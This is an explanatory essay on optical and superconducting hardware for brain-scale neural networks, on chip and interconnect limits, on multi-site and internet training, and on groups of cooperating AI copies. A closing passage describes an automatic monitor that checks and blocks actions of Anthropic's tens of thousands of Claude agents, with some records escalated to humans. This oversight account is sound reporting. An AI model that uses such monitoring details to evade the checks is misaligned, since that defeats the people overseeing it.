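Brightness can't be negative, so many designs also use the light's phase, meaning the position of its peaks and troughs. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam into two paths, delays the light slightly on one and recombines them. The recombined waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on how closely their peaks line up. If the delay shifts the phase by an angle θ, a fraction cos²(θ/2) of the light leaves through one exit and the rest through the other. For example, a shift of 60 degrees sends three quarters of the light through the first exit.

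A mesh of interferometers can mix many beams at once. In *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022), Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues built six-channel meshes at MIT, each from 15 interferometers. Each mesh can multiply six inputs by any 6 × 6 matrix that keeps the total amount of light constant.

A wide beam can do the same job without separate channels. Each point on a patterned surface spreads light across many detector pixels, so every pixel receives a weighted sum of the light from the whole surface. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, gives white paint as an extreme example. Light shining through it is multiplied by a random matrix with more than a million rows and a million columns, though nobody can choose the entries.

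Designers can also give each input its own wavelength, since light of different colours can share one channel. Tiny ring-shaped resonators, each tuned to one wavelength, then set the weights.

In homodyne detection, the weights are beams too. One detector measures the sum of two waves with heights a and b, another measures their difference, and subtracting the two readings gives the product:

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

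The machine sends the inputs and weights as two streams of pulses, and the detectors add up the products over time, so the machine doesn't need a separate component for each weight.

A neural network also needs a non-linear step after each sum. This step is hard to do optically because beams of light normally pass through one another with no effect, so many optical processors use electronics for it.

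### Energy per multiplication

The multiplications happen as the light travels and use almost no energy themselves. Most of the cost comes from getting numbers in and out. With an N × N matrix, the machine has to turn N inputs into light and N results back into digital numbers, but it gets N² multiplications in return. If each conversion takes an energy c, the energy per multiplication is

2Nc / N² = 2c / N

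so a matrix twice as wide halves it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues project this pattern for larger versions of their chip, with 54 femtojoules per operation for 64 channels, 27 for 128 and 14 for 256. The projection assumes better components than the chip has, and large batches of inputs.

Longer sums can also use less light per multiplication, because, as McMahon explains, the total optical energy needed for a given accuracy can stay the same however many terms the sum has. Even so, he thinks a matrix would probably have to be more than 10,000 wide before optics used less energy than current electronics. The widest matrix in the processors discussed below is 256.

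Lasers consume part of the energy that optical computing saves. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that PACE, a processor from the company Lightelligence, performs 4.21 trillion operations per second per watt excluding its laser and 2.38 trillion including it. The laser therefore uses over 40% of the power.

Conversion between analog and digital signals takes another large share. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a system that combines optical multiplication with digital electronics, and identifies this conversion as a major bottleneck. The system's overall efficiency is close to that of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics processor.

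An optical machine also has to load its weights and inputs, usually from electronic memory. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), memory traffic and data conversion can account for most of a system's energy use even when the optical part is very efficient. In *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing*, Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues (2026) included both in a model of an optical memory array running three scientific computing problems, and predicted an average of 2.5 trillion operations per second per watt.

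Limited precision is another drawback. McMahon says any analog computer has difficulty exceeding about 10 bits. When noise comes mainly from the randomness of the photons themselves, each extra bit takes about four times as many photons. Faster operation can also reduce accuracy. The four-wavelength chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) classified iris flowers with 93.3% accuracy at up to 30 billion pulses per second on each wavelength, but only 83.3% at 60 billion.

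### The processors built so far

The MIT chip uses light to run a complete but very small neural network, with three layers and 132 adjustable settings. The chip measures 6 × 5.7 millimetres. Between layers, each channel diverts a little of its light to a detector, whose current retunes a small ring that the rest of the light passes through. The fraction that gets through therefore depends on the brightness, which provides the non-linear step without converting the signal to digital form.

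Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained the network on the chip itself to recognise spoken vowels from six measurements of each sound. They nudged all 132 settings at once in a random direction, measured the error on 540 examples, then nudged the settings the opposite way and measured again. They used the difference between the two errors to work out which way to move the settings, and how far. On 294 new examples the chip was right 92.7% of the time, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights.

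Light crosses the chip in 435 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). MIT EECS's December 2024 announcement of the published version, *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, suggests uses such as laser ranging and telecommunications, where the data already arrive as light. But the chip is inefficient, using up to 9.8 picojoules per operation, or an estimated 11.7 with optimised driver circuits, mostly because it sets its weights with tiny heaters. The brain uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic operation.

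In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two much larger processors, both built by companies. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, by Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, describes Lightmatter's processor, which has four optical cores, each with a 128 × 128 matrix. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, or one per nanosecond for each weight in the matrices. According to Physics World, it uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

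Lightmatter's processor runs older standard AI models, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. It gives groups of numbers a shared exponent, which lets its low-precision optical parts handle a wider range of values. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that ResNet kept 97.8% of its usual accuracy on a standard image test without retraining. They work for Lightelligence, a competitor of Lightmatter, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

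Lightelligence designed PACE more for short delays than for total speed. In *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) describe more than 16,000 optical components that multiply by a 64 × 64 matrix up to a billion times a second, with a delay as short as 3 nanoseconds. They tested it on Ising problems, in which many two-way switches influence one another and the solver has to find the arrangement that best fits those influences. The program feeds each result back in as the next input, so a short delay matters more than the number of operations. Liu and colleagues say that PACE solved these problems about a hundred times faster than commercial graphics processors. That figure is a company's claim about its own product, as are the specifications in Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* for the successor, which has a 128 × 128 matrix and over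 40,000 optical devices.

LightGen, an image-generating chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has millions of "photonic neurons", according to Chen, Sun and colleagues in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (*Science*, 2025). Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026) puts the number above 2 million. That is a lot for an optical chip, but it isn't comparable with a count of biological neurons, because each of those has thousands of synapses that can change separately.

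The highest speed claimed in 2026 comes from a preprint, *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chip with a 256 × 256 grid of homodyne units. Zhou and colleagues report 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second at about 6 bits of precision, and 330 trillion operations per second per watt. A grid of 256 × 100 units would reach that speed at 20 to 128 billion pulses per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Driving that many rows and columns independently would take 356 input channels, but the experiment had 64 transmitters, so the total probably combines measurements of separate channels. They also used the system with a language model of half a billion parameters and report that it produced accurate text.

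The table shows how much efficiency figures depend on what they include.

| Processor | What the figure covers | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' processor | Claimed with conversion costs shared across many operations | 330 |
| Taichi, a research chip | On-chip energy only | 160 |
| PACE | Without laser | 4.21 |
| PACE | With laser | 2.38 |
| Lightmatter's processor | Electrical power plus light | 0.82 |
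| MIT chip | With estimated driver circuits | 0.085 |
| Nvidia H100 | Rated figure | 5.65 |
| Brain | All of its power | 3.5 to 35 |

The rows differ in precision, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the two large processors with fairly complete figures are less efficient than an H100, and the only optical figures above the brain's range are the narrowest or least tested. Lightmatter's true efficiency could be lower than the table shows, because a laser draws more power than it emits as light, and the 78 watts may not include the extra power.

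No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of any of these processors. According to Nature Asia's summary of the two company papers, both teams consider their systems scalable but in need of further optimisation. Lightmatter has since changed its priorities, and says in *A New Kind of Computer*, its account of the processor, that it is now fully committed to using light to connect chips. It presents optical computing there as a look at the future.

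### The area needed for 10^14 optical weights

A component that guides light can't be much narrower than the light's wavelength inside it, or the light leaks out. Most of these chips use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres in air and just under half a micrometre in silicon. Components that control light are larger, because the light has to travel some distance through them before its phase changes enough. The heaters on the MIT chip are 200 micrometres long, and its rings are 40 micrometres across. By comparison, TSMC's densest on-chip memory stores a bit in less than 0.03 square micrometres.

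McMahon puts the highest density of components on flat optical chips at about a million per square centimetre, compared with 10 billion transistors. If each component held one weight, 10^14 weights would cover 10,000 square metres, or one hectare. Real processors need much more space:

| Basis | Area per weight or multiplying unit (square micrometres) | Area for 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon's highest component density | 100 | 0.01 square kilometres |
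| Zhou and colleagues' homodyne unit | up to 6,400 | up to 0.64 square kilometres |
| Lightmatter's core, with its analog circuits | 21,000 | 2.1 square kilometres |
| MIT chip, whole area | 260,000 | 26 square kilometres |

Even the smallest of these areas would take about 141,000 standard wafers, whereas 175 wafers of TSMC's memory could store the same number of weights at 4.7 bits each. Stacked at full thickness with no gaps, the optical wafers would fill nearly 8 cubic metres, about 6,000 times the volume of a brain. Lightmatter's version would fill about 1,650 cubic metres. With 10^15 weights, these wafer counts and volumes would be ten times as large.

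Interferometer meshes grow especially quickly because they need one interferometer per weight, and doubling the inputs quadruples the weights. I-Connect007 quotes Ryan Hamerly, who worked on both the MIT chip and Zhou and colleagues' processor, as saying that such designs can never handle more than about 100 input neurons per layer. Meshes that can also send light round in loops are smaller still. *LightIN* describes a mesh with 40 adjustable units, which multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, as among the largest so far. Physics World reports that Lightmatter's team thinks one chip of its own design could hold a 512 × 512 matrix, but that is still only 262,144 weights.

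### Using the same parts again

An optical machine doesn't need a component for every synapse if it can reuse its components quickly enough. One to eleven of Lightmatter's processors could do arithmetic fast enough to match the brain's synaptic operations, even though each has only 65,536 weights.

The other weights would have to be stored in electronic memory, which would still need to deliver the 800 terabytes per second that a network with 10^14 synapses reads at one spike per second. The machine would also have to convert each weight into an optical setting or a pulse of light. An N-by-N matrix has N² weights but only N inputs, so if the weights must be converted too, the energy per multiplication no longer falls as the matrix grows.

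Batching can restore the saving. In a homodyne grid, each row can carry a different user's data, and all the rows share the weights that arrive along the columns. With 256 users, the machine converts each weight once and uses it 256 times. A model of a single brain counts as only one user, so it can't share weights this way. Many copies of the model could, but only until they began to learn different things.

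Reuse also works poorly with sparse activity. Unlike a neuromorphic chip, a standard optical matrix multiplies by every weight, even when the input is zero. This matters little if the weights stay in place, but a machine that has to load them would use most of its memory traffic on weights that are multiplied by zero, unless electronics first picked out the ones it needed.

### More wavelengths

McMahon estimates that light has about 100,000 times the usable bandwidth of electronics, and a single light source can produce more than 10 million separate wavelengths. In many designs, however, a component applies the same weight to every wavelength that passes through it. Extra wavelengths then let the machine process more inputs at once, as batching does, but not store more synapses. Giving each wavelength its own weight usually requires a separate ring for each, which takes up more area.

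Wavelengths that are too close together also interfere with one another. *Scaling Photonic Tensor Cores with Unary and Homodyne Designs* (2026) compares five ring-based designs and finds that homodyne detection scales best, because it avoids the limits on how closely wavelengths can be spaced.

### Leaving the chip

Light can also travel outside a flat chip. Commercial spatial light modulators, which are screens whose pixels change the light that hits them, have 1 to 10 million adjustable pixels, and researchers have used about half a million of them to do one multiplication each in a single pass of light. McMahon expects that surfaces with fixed patterns could hold more than a billion weights on 100 square centimetres. At that density, 10^14 weights would take up 1,000 square metres, a tenth of the smallest area for flat chips. However, fixed weights can't be updated for learning, and the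 screens used for adjustable weights typically take milliseconds to change.

McMahon thinks the most promising near-term design is a free-space machine that multiplies by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix once every nanosecond. It would perform 10^17 multiplications per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain. But it would hold only 10^8 weights, a millionth of the number in a brain with 10^14 synapses. McMahon believes it could be built by scaling up existing kinds of components, but calls this a major engineering undertaking.

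A solid block of optical material could in principle match the density of the brain's synapses. McMahon estimates that light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres can resolve about 10^15 points in a cube five centimetres wide. Such a cube has a tenth of the brain's volume and at least as many points as the brain has synapses. Heat would be less of an obstacle than in stacked electronics. Light lost inside silicon channels mostly scatters out through the surface instead of warming the interior, as long as designers keep components that absorb light out of the block.

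He warns that a distinguishable point isn't equivalent to a transistor, and the device should be judged by how much computation and memory it achieves as a whole. Writing 10^14 separate weights into such a block, and changing each one as the machine learned, is far beyond current manufacturing. Detectors and modulators at its faces would also give off heat.

### Where optics can beat electronics

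McMahon considers the most important advantages of optical computers to be bandwidth, the number of beams that can work in parallel, and the tiny energy loss as light travels. He rejects the common explanation that they would be fast because light is fast. Signals in the wires of an ordinary chip travel at about a fifth of the speed of light in empty space, and light in silicon channels travels at about two fifths, so the difference is small. An optical machine probably needs to combine more than one of the three advantages, because electronics already does very well on parallelism. An H100, for example, performs about 4 million multiplications in each clock cycle.

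Light beams can also cross without disturbing one another, unlike wires. Optics can copy one signal to more than a thousand destinations, whereas a digital gate usually drives fewer than ten before the signal needs boosting. Optics therefore suits neurons with thousands of synapses better than ordinary wiring does.

McMahon thinks general-purpose optical computers remain out of reach. They would need exact results, which require digital logic, and no optical transistor competes with the electronic kind. Light loss also makes deep networks difficult. Only a tenth of the light gets through the MIT chip, counting the loss where the fibre joins it, so a much deeper network would probably need amplifiers along the way.

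McMahon advises designers not to compete with digital processors at the tasks those processors do best. He expects optical processors to succeed first where the input is already light, such as in cameras, microscopes and fibre networks, because the input doesn't have to be converted from an electronic signal. Simulating a brain from weights stored in electronic memory is close to the opposite case, because the weights would have to be converted for optical use.

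### Spikes of light between superconducting neurons

The proposal closest to a brain-like optical supercomputer is the superconducting optoelectronic network, which Jeffrey Shainline and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have spent years designing. It uses light only to carry spikes, while superconducting circuits do the computing. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough.

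In *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020), Shainline starts from the smallest possible signal, one photon per synapse. The photon hits a superconducting wire carrying current and briefly destroys its superconductivity, which diverts the current into a neighbouring circuit. There it triggers Josephson junctions, switches made of two superconductors joined by a weak link, which add a small current to a loop. The current through one junction sets the synaptic weight, and so how much current each photon adds.

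The loop has no resistance, so the current can keep flowing and serve as a memory of recent input, much like the voltage of a biological neuron. Once the combined signal passes a threshold, the neuron switches on a tiny light source. Channels on several stacked layers carry its photons to the synapses of other neurons. The synapses can also learn, and single photons trigger each step of the change in weight.

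In *Circuit designs for superconducting optoelectronic loop neurons*, Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2018) calculate that the light source would need to emit pulses of 10,000 photons up to 20 million times a second at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, and turn at least a thousandth of its energy into light. They say this would be enough for thousands of connections per neuron, comparable to the brain, and 30,000 times the brain's speed. Speed here refers to the firing rate, since 20 million spikes per second is 30,000 times about 670, which is near the upper end for biological neurons.

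Those requirements allow a rough estimate of how much power the light sources would use. A near-infrared photon carries about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so at that efficiency a pulse of 10,000 photons uses 1.6 picojoules, less than a tenth of the energy of a biological spike. With 86 billion neurons firing 0.7 times a second, the light sources would use about 0.1 watts at brain speed and 2,900 watts at 30,000 times brain speed.

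Cooling would multiply the power use. A perfect refrigerator uses about 70 watts to move one watt of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, which would add 200 kilowatts at the higher speed. Real refrigerators use several times more, so the total would be near a megawatt, not counting the detectors and superconducting circuits. Hardware that used as much energy per operation as the brain would need 600 kilowatts at that speed, so this machine might come fairly close to the brain's efficiency even with cooling. Shainline considers the refrigeration worthwhile if the cold makes both single-photon detectors and silicon light sources practical.

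A superconducting network wouldn't match the brain's density, because every synapse needs its own detector and loop. Even if each synapse were only as large as one of the smallest optical components, 10^14 of them would cover a hectare of wafers. The stack of wafers would be about two metres wide, which is small enough for signals to cross it between spikes. A neuron firing 20 million times per second spikes every 50 nanoseconds, and light in a silicon channel travels about six metres in that time.

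Researchers have built many of the parts. *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses* (2022) reports working synapses. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) cites a later version with built-in memory that can hold several states. It also cites silicon light sources connected to superconducting detectors by channels on the chip. *Relating Superconducting Optoelectronic Networks to Classical Neurodynamics* (2024) cites a 10 × 100 array of channels for routing light between neurons. Nobody appears to have shown a large network of complete neurons that send light to one another.

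The light source is the main uncertainty. Shainline writes that the prospect of "brain-scale systems with 30,000 times the speed" depends on silicon light sources that meet the specification. Driving them is also difficult, because they need about one volt and it is hard to get more than a millivolt from superconducting circuits. Researchers have made a superconducting switch that uses heat to reach the required voltage. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* (2018) describes the networks as a "symbiotic technology" meant to complement established neural hardware, not replace it.

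## Joining many machines into one system

Every machine big enough to hold a brain-sized network consists of many chips, so its speed depends on the links between them as well as on the chips. The links must be fastest when engineers divide one network among many chips, because each part needs the others' output before it can continue, often thousands of times a second. If several sites train one AI model together, each can keep its own full copy and combine what it has learned with the others every few seconds, or even every half hour. An ordinary internet connection is fast enough for separate copies of a finished model to work together by sending each other messages.

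### How far apart the parts of one brain could be

A signal that travels along an axon at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres. So a machine that ran a brain model in real time could have one half in Paris and the other in Warsaw, and signals between them would take no longer than they do in the brain. A machine that ran the model faster would have to be more compact, because its signals would have less time to arrive.

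Switches use up some of this time. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, allows 28 microseconds at each data centre for turning light into an electrical signal and back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives a figure of about one microsecond for a single message inside a data centre over InfiniBand, a fast type of link. The table shows how far the signal can travel in the time left after one of these delays.

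| Speed relative to the brain | Time available | Fibre alone | After a 1-microsecond link | After a 28-microsecond switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 2,000 km | 2,000 km | 1,994 km |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 2 km | 1.8 km | too late |
| 1,000,000 | 10 ns | 2 m | too late | too late |

A machine running at 10,000 times brain speed has only one microsecond to read the address on a message and route the message. A faster machine would not have time to do this, so it would need a dedicated wire or light channel for each connection, as in Shainline's superconducting design.

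Short connections in the brain leave much less time for signals to travel between machines than long ones do. At 10 metres per second, a signal reaches a neuron one millimetre away in a tenth of a millisecond, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through fibre in that time. Designers spreading a brain model over several cities would therefore have to divide it where the connections are long and few. The obvious place is between the brain's two halves, since most of the traffic between them runs through a single bundle of roughly 200 million axons.

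That traffic is light. Five bytes are enough to identify which neuron in the brain fired. If each axon in the bundle carries 0.7 spikes a second, the two halves exchange about 5.6 gigabits per second, which a fast office network could handle. Sending every spike in the brain once would take 2.4 terabits per second. By Epoch AI's figures, one rack of 72 Nvidia processors has 28.8 terabits per second of outside connections, and the transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200.

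Real machines need more than these totals because a spike usually has targets on many chips, and each may need its own message. CerebroSim's messages were also far too small to use its links efficiently. Traffic grows in proportion to speed, so at a million times brain speed the two halves would exchange 5.6 petabits per second, the capacity of 28 MAREA cables.

Conventional AI models are harder to spread out. Suppose a language model's 100 layers are split evenly between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Each token depends on the one before it, so the signal has to cross to the second site and come back before the model can start on the next token. The round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which limits the model to 100 tokens a second. If engineers instead divided every layer between the sites, the two would have to exchange partial sums about twice per layer, and 200 exchanges at 5 milliseconds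 each would add a second to every token.

### Why more chips give less and less

Some of the work in any large computation has to happen in sequence, and extra chips do nothing to shorten it. If a fraction s of a job is sequential and n chips share the rest equally, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the sequential part of a job limits how much faster extra chips can make it. If 1% of the job is sequential, 100 chips make it 50 times faster and 10,000 make it 99 times faster. No number of chips can make it more than 100 times faster.

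Waiting for the slowest chip to finish each step adds further delay. If each chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a brief delay in any step, a system with 1,000 chips is delayed in 63% of steps, and a system with 10,000 chips is delayed in practically all of them.

Chips also wait for one another's results. A common way to divide an AI model is to give each group of chips a few consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. If all the data went through together, only one group would be working at a time. Engineers therefore cut the data into pieces and send them through one after another. With N groups and m pieces, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the fraction of time each group spends idle as

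(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

Eight groups are idle 87.5% of the time with one piece, but only 18% of the time with 32 pieces. A schedule that Qi and colleagues published in 2024 can remove the idle time by putting off the calculations that no other group is waiting for.

As engineers divide a fixed amount of work among more chips, each chip's matrices shrink, and eventually the chips spend most of their time moving data. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes d³ multiplications but requires moving only about 3d² numbers, so a chip does about d/3 multiplications for each number it moves. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it needs matrices with about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy.

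### How large one training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these relationships to estimate the largest AI model that anyone could train in three months. Training goes in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the chips work out how to change the weights to reduce its errors on that text, on average. More chips can share a larger batch, but larger batches eventually stop helping. By the approximation they use, the progress made in one step is proportional to

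1 / (1 + B/b)

where b is the batch size and B, called the critical batch size, depends on the model and the data. A batch of size B makes half as much progress as an infinitely large one. A batch ten times that size makes 91% as much, so ten times the work buys less than twice the progress.

Beyond that point, training can only get faster if each step takes less time, and a step can't be shorter than the sum of its unavoidable delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications on the forward pass and two rounds of them on the backward pass, and each of these four stages takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about two billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 tokens per weight, the largest model that can be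 trained in that time, however many chips are used, has about 430 trillion weights and needs about 2 × 10^31 floating point operations.

Efficiency drops long before then. On H100s with ordinary links, it starts to fall noticeably for training runs of about 2 × 10^28 operations, because the links can't carry enough data. That is roughly a hundred times the size of the largest training run when the estimate was made.

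Shorter delays and faster connections would both help, but mainly in combination. In their simulations, cutting every delay to a tenth let the system reach 10^29 operations before efficiency fell. Connecting all the chips as fast as the eight inside one server raised that limit to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31, thousands of times the original figure.

Optical links are the most likely way to get the extra bandwidth, because copper wires can carry the fastest signals only a few metres. Google already groups 4,096 of its AI chips around a shared optical switch and keeps one copy of the model in each group, according to *Multicluster training*. But a signal in fibre still has to pass through electronics at both ends, so optical links increase bandwidth more than they reduce delay.

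The weakest part of the analysis is the batch size. The simple version of the model assumes about 4 million tokens, but Epoch AI notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million. The limits grow with the square of the batch size, so batches that large would raise them about 250-fold for a conventional model of the same depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a more generous rule for how batches grow with model size, which they consider rather optimistic. It moved the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33. They also assume that chips never fail, which makes the limits too high, because some chips in a cluster of a million will fail. The two batch-size rules give results five orders of magnitude apart, so the figures can't be used to predict where training will actually stop growing.

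Large batches are also possible only because a model can learn from millions of unrelated pieces of text at once. A single brain model that learned from its own experience would have to learn from one stream of events in order, so it couldn't split its training among sites in this way.

### Training at several sites

Few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, which gives companies a practical reason to train a model at several sites. Epoch AI worked through a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre connects them. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days.

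Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes its share of every batch. The sites then pass their proposed changes around a ring, add them up and apply the total to every copy. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI wants each exchange to take less than 250 milliseconds, so that communication lengthens the run by no more than 5%.

Distance accounts for only a tenth of that time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network, and the switches at all 23 sites add less than one millisecond. Sending the data takes the rest. With links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* earlier estimated the bandwidth between sites at 4 to 20 petabits per second.

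Linking the data centres would cost little compared with building and equipping them. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The computers would cost about another $150 billion.

The plan depends on the huge batches, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. A 0.22-second exchange between sites after every step would then make the run about 80% longer, unless the sites could compute and communicate at the same time.

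Developers have already done this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI coordinated many sites to train GPT-4.5. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres by fibre.

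Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power for it. More sites mean more permits and more links that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than fibre between cities allows.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies don't have petabit links. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sharing DeepSeek-V3's weight changes would take eight days per step, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

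DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. Participants then share and combine their total weight changes, and all continue from the same new weights. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, with only a small loss of quality.

Training becomes less efficient as participants are added, because copies that train separately drift apart. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result. Participants can save more bandwidth by rounding their model updates to 4 or 8 bits or sending only the largest ones, and they can keep training while the data travels. Decoupled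 DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2026, lets a run mix different kinds of chips and continue when some fail.

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was among the largest models trained over the internet by the end of 2025. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took up 16% of the time. The largest runs over the internet used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. A network called Templar was then training a model with 72 billion weights, at about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre.

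Training over the internet has grown 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. But Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, and thinks the main obstacle will be gathering enough chips, not bandwidth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Running at that speed for 100 days would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

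Some kinds of training suit slow links better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the work goes into the attempts. Machines can make these independently, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way.

DiLoCo depends on every participant having a complete model. It doesn't help run a brain divided between machines, because half a brain can't work for 38 minutes without the other half.

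### Copies that work together

Complete models can work together by exchanging messages, without combining their weights. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a group of lesser minds a collective superintelligence if it performs vastly better than any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. He distinguishes this from a single mind that thinks much faster than a person and one that thinks much better. Companies and scientific communities already achieve things no individual could, and a collective superintelligence would achieve much more.

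Copies of a language model need little bandwidth to exchange text. If 30,000 copies each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four letters per token, their combined output would be 48 megabits per second, which a typical home connection could upload.

Bostrom lists easy duplication, shared memories and shared goals among the advantages that copies of software have over human colleagues. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which the outside connections of a single Nvidia rack could transmit in about a third of a second. A brain model with 800 terabytes of synapse data would take nearly four minutes over the same connections. Each human expert, by contrast, takes decades to train. Copies with the same weights can also save energy through batching, and they keep this advantage if they share what they learn as text instead of changing their weights.

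Coordination takes up some of the gain. A group of 30,000 has 450 million possible pairs, far too many for every member to stay in touch with all the others, so a large group has to divide its work and pass results through intermediaries. Each copy also has to read the others' work before building on it. Bostrom thought a collective would do best on problems that divide easily into parts. If every step of a problem depends on all the others and can't be checked separately, many lesser minds may never solve it.

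Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies that always make the same mistakes are still wrong 10% of the time. Real copies fall in between, because random choices and different instructions lead them to different answers.

When copies average their numerical estimates, simple statistics shows how much the extra ones are worth. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then n copies are worth

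1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's law with correlation in place of the sequential fraction. At a correlation of 0.1, even 30,000 copies are worth no more than ten independent estimators.

The formula doesn't apply when somebody can check the answers. If a computer can test a program or verify a proof, only one copy has to get it right. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Large groups of copies should therefore do best on work that a machine can check.

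### What large groups of agents have achieved

AI companies already run models as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use software tools. In one AI safety project, agents based on Anthropic's model Claude closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week, according to the news site gentic.news. The agents used 800 hours of computing and about $18,000. This is an impressive result on a problem with a clear score, but it doesn't show how much the agents gained from working as a group, because it compares them with people rather than with a single agent given the same 800 hours.

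Anthropic has since used agents on a much larger scale. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in August 2026 the company had over 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time. Many work on separate tasks for different employees, so they don't form one mind, or necessarily even one team.

Supervising the agents is a substantial job. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Another system flags around 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people.

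The best outside evidence of what all this activity produces comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks on which many copies should help most. Anthropic had METR remove details from the published report, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard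 to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

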